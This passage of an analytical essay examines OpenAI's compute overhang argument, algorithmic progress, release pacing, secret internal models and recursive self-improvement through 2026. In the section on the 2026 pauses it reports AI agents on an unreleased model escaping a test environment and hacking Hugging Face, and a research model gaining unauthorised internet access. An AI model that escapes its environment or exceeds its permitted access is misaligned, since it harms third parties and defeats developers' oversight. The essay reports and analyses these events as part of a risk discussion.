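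On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument an excuse and say Altman's rush to build hardware showed it to be hollow. They advise readers not to give an argument extra weight just because an AI executive made it. That advice is sound, but if Altman was insincere, that wouldn't make the argument false. His conduct is evidence about how much concern over a compute overhang influenced OpenAI's decisions. Whether idle compute speeds up takeoff is a separate question, and the critics who accuse Altman of enlarging the overhang mostly assume that it does.

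### Possible defences

OpenAI can fairly reply that it never promised to limit its own purchases. It said that the leading developers might at some point need to agree on a limit, and they haven't done so. A developer that held back alone would mostly have left scarce chips for its rivals. This reply works well for chips that suppliers would have made anyway, but less well for the Ohio campus, which SB Energy is building with OpenAI as its tenant. It also doesn't address the effect described in the footnote, because extra chips add to the stock available to a new AI whether or not developers have agreed on a limit.

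A second reply is that the new chips will mostly serve users, and so have little to do with training ever larger models. The commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued this in 2025, saying that inference and smaller experiments need a great deal of compute and that OpenAI was now building its own capacity for both. The commenter also doubted that anyone would have a single 5-gigawatt training system before the end of 2028. Spending estimates for 2024 support the claim that large training runs use a small share of OpenAI's compute, but not the claim that most of it serves users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, with about $5 billion going to research and training and about $2 billion to running models for users. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went to experiments.

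The share of compute used to serve users has probably grown since then, because people have begun using agents that work for hours. But it would have to grow enormously to fill the capacity on order. Another commenter guessed in 2025 that each leading AI company needed one or two gigawatts to serve its users, while the three chip deals total 26 gigawatts.

Even if inference does fill the new data centres, the second reply answers only the worry about giant training runs. The danger that Sandberg described in 2010 comes from running many copies of a finished AI, which is inference. OpenAI already uses inference for research. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, reported in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Friar also described Jalapeño, a chip that the company designed for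 inference. In tests on three public models, it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text per unit of power as the commercial systems it was compared with. Such a chip may be of little use for training the next model, but it would be well suited to running thousands of AI researchers.

Someone could also argue that chips used as soon as they are made are never idle. A commenter who works on AI chips defended the $7 trillion plan this way. If investors had ignored AI for another 20 years while the price of compute halved every two or three years, the commenter argued, the same hardware would cost $27 billion, and somebody would eventually train something dangerous on it without any experience of weaker systems. If developers install each new batch of chips right away, they get feedback at every step. The commenter added that chips designed for today's kind of neural network may not be able to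 run a very different one.

Another participant objected to the comparison because nobody had proposed a world without OpenAI or AI research. The question was whether Altman should also raise money for chip factories. The point about specialised chips is good, but an extra chip that can run only some future algorithms still increases the number of chips those algorithms can use.

The shortage of chips in 2026 supports the narrow claim that they aren't idle. OpenAI was short of capacity all year, and in September it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month plan because demand for its Astra model was so high, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But chips in use can be reassigned. In March OpenAI moved computing power from Sora, its video generator, to Codex, its coding agent, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says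 OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). It could also move chips from serving customers to automated research. If it moved the same share of its chips in each case, a 10-gigawatt fleet would gain five times as many automated researchers as a 2-gigawatt fleet.

The same defence can be made for building chip factories early. If nobody builds them now, the money for them piles up, and somebody might build a great many later. One participant in the discussion called this a "fab" overhang, after the industry's word for chip factories, but conceded that they might have got carried away with the idea. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that the money exists, since Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for three years of TSMC's investment. But factories take years to build and equip, so the money can't produce a sudden jump, whereas installed chips can take a new program in days. Building the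 factories early therefore replaces an overhang that can only be used up slowly with one that can be used up quickly.

The last possibility is that Altman changed his mind. OpenAI's statements since 2025 fit this, because they treat gradual progress as a fact and don't mention idle chips. When Altman explains why he wants so much compute, he talks about abundance. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), that OpenAI planned to put a great superintelligence in everybody's hands. It would invest in infrastructure, chips and energy to make that intelligence "super abundant and super cheap", and people would work out how to improve the world with it.

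That is a coherent reason to build data centres, and someone could hold it in good faith. A person who cares mostly about people alive today may well accept more risk in return for earlier benefits. But the footnote gave a different reason to hurry in 2023, the compute overhang, and Altman doesn't seem to have publicly explained what became of it. If OpenAI stopped believing in the overhang and hurried just as much, it probably hadn't influenced the company's decisions much. A participant in the 2023 discussion of the essay already suspected that the footnote rationalised what Altman wanted to do anyway.

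### The pauses of 2026

In late July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training, for two weeks. It cited the hack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules.

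The halt was partial. The largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold, while smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman told TIME that OpenAI might not be the company people expected to slow down over new risks, but that it had always thought of itself as one that would. In early September he went further, saying he expected companies like his to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up, as Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

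These were one company's decisions, whereas the 2023 essay had imagined an agreement. In August Anthropic's position was that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping. By 11 September Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown that month. The "some point" at which the 2023 essay had imagined an agreement seemed to be getting close.

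The pauses themselves added almost nothing to the compute overhang. OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. If it still does, the two pauses, about 25 days in all, allowed it to grow by

3^(25 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.08

or about 8%, and the largest runs were on hold for somewhat longer than that. The chips that would have done the training also had plenty of other work, because Astra came out within weeks of the first pause and used up so much capacity that OpenAI had to turn new subscribers away.

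A longer agreement of the kind OpenAI described in 2023 would be another matter. Suppose the leading developers agreed that their largest training runs could grow by only half each year, while their fleets of chips went on tripling. The possible run would then grow twice as fast as the permitted one, and after three years the gap between them would have widened by a factor of

(3 ÷ 1.5)³ = 8

If the agreement collapsed at that point, each developer's next training run could be eight times larger, relative to its last one, than it otherwise could have been. Limiting training while expanding the supply of chips creates the overhang that Altman's footnote warned about. Developers could avoid this by also slowing their chip purchases, or by letting the permitted size of training runs gradually catch up with their compute before the agreement ended.

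Slowing the purchases would be hard now. OpenAI announced the Ohio lease on 17 August, the day before it announced the training pause, and in mid-November it signed for another 457 megawatts of AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). If OpenAI abandoned the Ohio lease, SB Energy would look for another tenant, and Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if it can't find one. So the site would probably still fill with chips, perhaps running a competitor's models. Anthropic seems to have less freedom than OpenAI, since AIStockWire lists $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Both companies will need revenue from the capacity they have promised to pay for, and under a limit on training they would have to earn it by running existing models for more customers.

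The size of the new sites makes one part of the 2023 proposals easier, because an inspection agency that tracked energy use could hardly overlook a 10-gigawatt campus with its own power plant. The agency would have more trouble telling from outside whether the chips were serving customers, training a new model or running AI systems that do research.

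## Better algorithms: can step-by-step release prevent a jump?

Even an inspector who knew what every chip in a data centre was doing couldn't predict how much more those chips might do a year later. A 10-gigawatt campus takes years to build, but a company can put a better algorithm on all its machines within days. Altman's footnote dealt only with compute. Steady releases help with a jump caused by algorithms only if they lead people to find and use better methods sooner, in smaller steps.

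### One discovery on two fleets

Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that does the same work with a tenth of the computation makes every chip that can run it count as ten.

Suppose one fleet has 100,000 chips and another has 10 million. Suppose also that one copy of an AI researcher needs eight chips, the earlier guess for GPT-4, and that training some dangerous model would take three months on 50 million chips. These two requirements are only illustrations.

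| | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Equivalent in old chips after a tenfold better method | 1 million | 100 million |
| AI researchers it can run before | 12,500 | 1.25 million |
| AI researchers it can run after | 125,000 | 12.5 million |
| Can it train the dangerous model? | No, even with the method | Only with the method |

The method multiplies both fleets by ten. Model quality has so far risen roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so both owners could expect about the same improvement in their next model. But the owner of the large fleet gains 11 million AI researchers, while the owner of the small fleet gains 112,500. The owner of the large fleet is also close enough to the dangerous model to reach it with one discovery. The large fleet is a hundred times the size of the small one, and the world's stock of AI compute grew by about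 the same factor between 2022 and 2026.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement left after accounting for extra training compute. The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. Using data on hundreds of models, the paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

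Newer estimates vary a good deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Some cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and others also include everything developers do to the model afterwards.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
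| Pretraining, 2012–2023 (2024 estimate) | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| Pretraining of small models (2025) | 1.5 times | 68 months |
| Pretraining of the largest models (2025) | 2.5 times | 30 months |
| All stages of training (2025) | 3.5 times | 22 months |
| All stages of training (2026) | 10 times | 12 months |

The last column, calculated from the rates, helps in judging the size of a jump. A method that was ten times better and arrived all at once would deliver between one and almost six years of ordinary progress. The 2026 estimate is hard to reconcile with the figure of tenfold a year for total effective compute. Training compute alone has grown four- to fivefold a year, so if algorithms now improve tenfold a year, the total is above fortyfold. The recent estimates are shaky because developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

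### Why the size of the fleet changes the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, took out one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped: multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the type of network used before 2017, but using all the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain. A backlog of unused methods may therefore add much less than their separate benefits suggest.

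Even with generous allowances for inventions they couldn't test, the researchers found less than a hundredfold gain for small models. Most of the remaining gain came from inventions that help large models more. The main one is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. It needed about 8 times less computation than the older network to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower level. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training text added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that the researchers could explain, and many small refinements account for the rest.

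Ho and colleagues had judged this effect negligible because allowing for it barely changed how well their equations fitted the data. Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly, which is better evidence. But their models had at most 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude to get the figures for 2023. When they varied their key estimate by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still accounted for most of the explained gain.

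If an invention is worth more on a larger scale, the comparison of the two fleets understates the danger. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version:

capability = the smaller of (algorithms, compute) × compute

Suppose the quality of algorithms is 3. A developer with a compute of 10 has a capability of 3 × 10 = 30, and one with a compute of 100 has 300. Then someone discovers algorithms with a quality of 1,000. The small developer's capability rises only to 10 × 10 = 100, because it lacks the compute to use algorithms of a quality above 10, while the large developer's rises to 100 × 100 = 10,000. The discovery multiplies the small developer's capability by about 3 and the large developer's by about 33. Real inventions are less extreme, but the extra chips bought since ChatGPT have probably raised the limit on how much a single discovery can increase capability.

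This also means that algorithmic progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. Developers would still find better methods, but they would lack the compute to get the full benefit.

### Improving a finished model

Some methods improve a model without a new large training run. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere reviewed such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They included better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, software that lets a model work through a task in stages, and ways of choosing the best of many answers. To compare them, the researchers estimated how much more training compute would have given the same improvement. Most of the methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training the methods needed usually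 cost less than 1% of what it had cost to train the original model.

These figures came from published results on particular tests, and a method that helps a lot on one may do nothing on another. They still show that a model can improve considerably after release, on chips the company already owns.

Early release helps most with finding better ways to use a model, such as new prompts, because anyone with access can try them, whereas inventing a new network design requires a laboratory. If thousands of people experiment with a weak model, they find many of the easy gains while the consequences are small. Their methods often carry over to later models, so developers can expect their next model to be stronger than their own tests indicate. Asking a model to write out its reasoning spread this way in 2022, and two years later it became the basis of a much larger advance, models trained to reason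 at length before answering.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, released four months earlier. On an exam used to select the American mathematics olympiad team, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

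That was a jump on one exam. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three measures, the best description was one line for ordinary models and a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times faster. The fourth measure, in which a model gets five attempts at a programming problem and no tools, showed no acceleration.

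Those three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI also can't fully separate the effect of the new training method from that of other changes in the same months, such as letting models use more compute per question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. It also made the models much more expensive to run.

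The length of the tasks that models can complete has also been growing faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The author expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute, because a new method can grow much faster than total compute only while its share is small. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable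 Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

Reinforcement learning thus created a compute overhang within developers' own compute budgets. Few chips were idle in 2024, but developers could move many of them to a method that had been using hardly any. Altman's footnote doesn't cover this case, and using every chip fully wouldn't have prevented the overhang.

Earlier releases had given some warning. Anyone who had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 could see that written-out reasoning improved the answers, and OpenAI researchers published work in 2023 on rewarding a model for each correct step. But people who used GPT-4 could not tell that training on written-out reasoning would raise the exam score from 12% to 74%, or when that would happen. The release of o1 let outsiders see the change while its main effect was still on exam results and code.

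The release also spread the method quickly. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users and published few details of the training, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. Just over four months later, a Chinese company published a recipe for it.

### DeepSeek

That company was DeepSeek, which released a general model, V3, in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, for about two months on 2,048 chips, excluding earlier research and experiments. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek's paper explained how the company had rewarded the model for correct final answers.

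Many people took the low cost as a leap in efficiency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), writing that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip sales to China, but the arithmetic roughly supports him. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold, the cost of training a given model falls 4.5-fold a year. A $30 million run would then cost about $8.5 million ten months later. DeepSeek beat this trend, but by less than a factor of ten.

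*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets each developer reach a higher level with the same money. GPT-3 is an early example of the access effect. Two years after OpenAI trained it, the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. DeepSeek's later models were mostly another example. More companies could build something close to the world's strongest AI, but the strongest AI itself didn't suddenly improve.

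Specialists had some warning, because DeepSeek had published V3, with its cost and methods, a month before investors reacted on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The jump was in public awareness. DeepSeek's methods spread within days, and about a week after R1's release Hugging Face started a public project to reproduce it.

The worry about an algorithmic overhang is that companies with far more chips could use DeepSeek's published methods to jump ahead. DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, while the biggest American developers had hundreds of thousands. According to Pilz and colleagues, such companies should benefit from the same efficiency gain and reach any new abilities first. But none of them pulled a hundredfold ahead in the following months. They may already have had similar unpublished methods, or the gains may have overlapped with their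 own improvements, as in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Either way, DeepSeek's rivals gained less from the release than V3's low training cost had suggested.

### What regular releases can do

If a company's effective compute grows tenfold a year and it releases a model every two months, each model has about 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. If the company instead worked in secret for two years and then released its best model, the public would face a hundredfold step. Frequent releases therefore keep the steps small when progress comes from known methods, but they do not reduce the gain from a method nobody has found yet.

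Releases may also help people find methods sooner. They help with prompts and tools, and competitors can learn from a product which direction is worth exploring, as they did from o1. Revenue from products also pays for researchers and experiments. Hadshar and Lintz's reconstruction of OpenAI's case doesn't rely on any of these effects, but they are probably the best argument for using release to prevent an algorithmic overhang.

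The work on scale adds a reason to train large models early. Gundlach and colleagues note that an invention which depends on scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. Researchers might not recognise its value until someone tries it in a large run. If nobody does so for ten years while chips accumulate, many such inventions may remain undiscovered. It would have been better to find them while the largest chip fleets were modest, but those fleets have been large for some time.

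Participants in an online discussion of pauses disagreed about whether large training runs help or hinder the search for new ideas. One expected that, on balance, a pause would speed up algorithmic progress. Enormous runs might distract researchers from finding better algorithms, and if companies stopped scaling up, it would be cheaper to reach the cutting edge and a more varied set of researchers would compete on ideas. The same participant noted that a pause could also slow progress, because companies would have less revenue to put into research, AI assistants would be worse, and some lessons might need large runs. Another participant thought researchers would find a dangerous new method faster if scaling continued, because they would have better code assistants and more money.

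The first participant had grouped AI assistants with ordinary programming tools. That was no longer reasonable by 2026, so the reply looks stronger now. But if scaling up speeds the discovery of algorithms by producing better assistants, the faster discovery happens when AI is more capable and fleets are larger. It then uses up the algorithmic overhang and causes the jump at the same time.

### Thresholds and secret methods

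Regular releases help less if abilities appear suddenly. Pilz and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, which language models couldn't do below a certain size but learned with slightly more compute. A model just short of such a threshold looks harmless, so releasing it gives little warning of what the next model can do.

How much this matters for takeoff depends on how far apart the important capability levels are. One forecaster's best guess was that training an AI able to do all cognitive work would take 10,000 times more effective compute than training one able to do a fifth of it. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would leave four years for adjustment. But the same forecaster noted that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Training a model three times larger takes roughly ten times the compute, which is only one year's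 growth. The analogy is loose, since training a network has little in common with evolution, but it makes the shorter gap hard to rule out.

Pilz and colleagues expect that when an efficiency gain first makes a new ability possible, only the developers with the most compute will be able to use it. Those developers might have a temporary monopoly, and outsiders could then neither reproduce the model nor test it without the company's permission. The researchers add that developers who don't test rigorously may miss dangerous abilities, some of which are discovered only when many people have the model. This is a reason to let more people examine a model, but it applies equally to controlled access for testers, and in a public release the people who discover the danger may include some who want to exploit it.

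Companies also keep their methods secret, and releasing a model doesn't change that. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading developers may be able to stop their advances from reaching the rest of the industry, since the advances may depend on private data or on a particular combination of models, chips and software. For example, METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

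Secrecy has a mixed effect on the risk of a jump. While one company keeps a method to itself, only its own chips benefit, but a leak or theft would bring the gain to everyone else's chips all at once. Publishing each method as it appears would keep these unused gains from building up, but it would speed up every competitor. OpenAI releases products while withholding most of its training methods, which doesn't fully solve either problem, although rivals can work out a good deal from the product, as they did with o1.

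### AI systems that find the methods themselves

The biggest threat to a gradual transition is that AI could discover the remaining methods faster than people can adapt to them. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is AI helping to build its own successors. On their If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on RSI to argue that using every chip in advance wouldn't help. They also raise the problem that training hardware later becomes available to run copies. RSI was speculation in 2023, and by late 2026 the evidence on it was mixed.

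Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without extra people or chips. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, the score rises by about 6.5 points. Those 6.5 points must then raise the effective amount of research by at least a factor of 2.7, or about 15% per point.

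Anthropic's engineers estimated in a 2026 survey that its AI made them four times as productive. The best model then available to the public scored 16 points above the one Anthropic had sold early in 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. The gain per point was

4^(1 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.09

or 9%, which is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration. The engineers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive to reach the 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. And the 15% rests on an assumption that research effort and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. OpenAI's use of AI for its own coding grew much faster than that in 2026.

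The same paper explains why an acceleration might not last. Suppose training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other step costs as much as before. With AI, progress could therefore speed up suddenly and then stall on the parts of research that AI does badly.

#### The evidence for a speed-up

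The most striking evidence for a speed-up was METR's November assessment, for which METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the increase. Its estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times when it included Anthropic's newest internal models. People who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one step up with Claude Mythos.

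*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote the update, moved their estimates for an AI that outperforms a whole team of the best human researchers to 2027. But outsiders can't check the main evidence because Anthropic redacted it, and METR admitted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

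Models have also become better at deciding what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic between the company's models and human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result matters because a shortage of compute for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect AI research to slow down. Better decisions could ease that shortage by reducing the number of wasted experiments.

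OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. By mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at public prices, and the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record.

#### The evidence against

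OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably lag behind these figures, because compute and the least automated tasks limit it. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Deciding what to work on was a tiny share of what the agents did. Rising use is also a better measure of how much researchers rely on the tools than of how much faster they make discoveries.

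METR's own tests showed a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The speed-up seems to be greatest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and choosing a research direction isn't one of them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data from inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the tasks that forecasters inferred from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those OpenAI's models handled in its own research, and 41 times longer than the equivalent for Google. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a checkable result, unlike most work in a company.

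Cunningham and colleagues list further obstacles. AI's improvements to algorithms may soon bring diminishing returns. Some progress that looks algorithmic may come from better training data, and filtering pretraining text seems to give only a one-time gain. AI could perhaps keep designing new reinforcement learning exercises, though developers are only beginning to learn how to do this well. Politics can also limit the supply of compute. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

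If new ideas get harder to find, a company also needs more research effort every year to keep its old pace. Some of the work AI does will then only prevent a slowdown, and the company's progress will look no faster than before.

METR's estimate describes a single company, and others may be gaining less from AI, but the risk of a jump depends more on the fastest company than on the industry average. A twofold speed-up already affects what a release policy can achieve, though it falls well short of the explosion that Yudkowsky and Soares fear and doesn't prove that the feedback can sustain itself. If the same effective progress takes six months instead of a year, two months between models means a step of about 2.2 times instead of 1.5. To keep the steps as small as before, the company would have to release a model every month, which would halve the time it has to test each one.

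Restricting the largest models wouldn't stop the search for methods either. In August OpenAI restricted experiments on Astra for safety reasons, and the computing power used for them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Some of the methods they find on those smaller models will be ready for use on the larger ones when the restrictions end.

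## Models that are built but not released

When OpenAI restricted experiments on Astra in August, the restrictions applied to its own researchers. More often, a company that worries about a model withholds it from the public but keeps using it internally. The fourth premise of the case for early release is that this causes problems later, because the company's technology advances while everyone else's does not, and outsiders face a bigger step when the model is finally released.

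### What holding a model back does

A company that stops releasing models but keeps training them goes on learning, as AI Impacts observed. How far it gets ahead of its public products depends on how long it keeps each model and how fast the models improve. If effective compute grows tenfold a year,

hidden growth = 10^(months held back ÷ 12)

The hidden growth is then about 1.8 times after three months of secrecy and about 3.8 times after seven. If AI has doubled the pace of research, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the hidden growth is about 3.2 times after three months and about 15 times after seven.

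A delay before release doesn't by itself cause a jump in what the public sees. If a company releases every model exactly seven months after finishing it, the public sees the same steps as the staff, seven months later. The public sees larger steps only if the company skips some releases, or if its models improve faster and it doesn't release them more often. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* expects the second case, in which AI would progress smoothly inside the companies and in jumps outside them.

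Secret progress can also leak all at once, since a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, would gain the company's whole lead in a day. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026). Christiano argued that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, Christiano said, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of takeoff, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

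An unreleased model can affect outsiders without a thief, too, as the hack of Hugging Face in July showed.

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can study it and customers pay for it. Rivals learn what is possible and can train their own models on its answers. According to *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, another forum thread, OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this and hides its models' full reasoning to make it harder. But a release doesn't immediately change the developer's chips or private methods. The fourth premise can therefore be right about the internal-external gap, but that is no reason to think that releases shrink the compute or algorithmic overhang.

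### How long companies have held models back

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT on the older GPT-3.5. People who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 saw what looked like fifteen weeks of progress, but OpenAI could have shown them the same difference the day ChatGPT came out. The release schedule accounted for part of the speed that startled people that winter.

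The gap is harder to measure for later models because companies rarely publish when training finished. The best clues are results that a company announces before it releases the model that produced them.

| Unreleased model | Existed by | Comparable public model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
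| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | A DeepSeek mathematics model, November 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | about 2 months |
| The Claude version behind the Riemann proof | November 2026 | None by 24 November | unknown |

The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Amodei's remark in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months earlier. OpenAI's experimental model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said it wouldn't release anything that good at mathematics for several months. DeepSeek then released a model with a gold-medal score that anyone could download, so holding back OpenAI's model didn't keep the ability out of public hands for long.

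Anthropic held back Mythos because the model was so good at hacking. In an interview reported by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*Anthropic CEO阿莫代*, 2026), Amodei said the model could carry out every stage of a cyberattack by itself and had found 271 unknown flaws in Firefox. He said that defences weren't ready for it and that the delay had a clear commercial cost. Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026) lists Fable 5, the public counterpart to Mythos, among Anthropic's June launches.

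In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Anthropic had simply added some guardrails and released the model, and he compared the episode to OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 in 2019. He treats the delay as publicity, but it may also have been useful, because software makers had a couple of months to repair flaws before the public got a similar tool.

These few cases don't show companies holding models back for longer. At double the old pace of research, a two-month delay leaves growth of about 2.2 times unreleased, less than a seven-month delay did at the old pace. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also rose only slightly when METR included the newest internal models.

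In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that, according to insiders, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills had more than two dozen sources, but readers can't check any of them. In a better-documented example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. The gap between Anthropic's unreleased and public models was probably large at the time, at least in mathematics.

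### Amodei's waiting period

These cases concern what the public can use, whereas Amodei's latest proposal concerns what a company may do with its own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development because he thinks that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely. But he wants companies to slow down for what he calls the most treacherous stretch, and he proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

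Amodei proposes a rule that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He wants to stop AI systems from building their successors in a chain with no human intervention or understanding. The rule would not require companies to release the model during the wait or afterwards.

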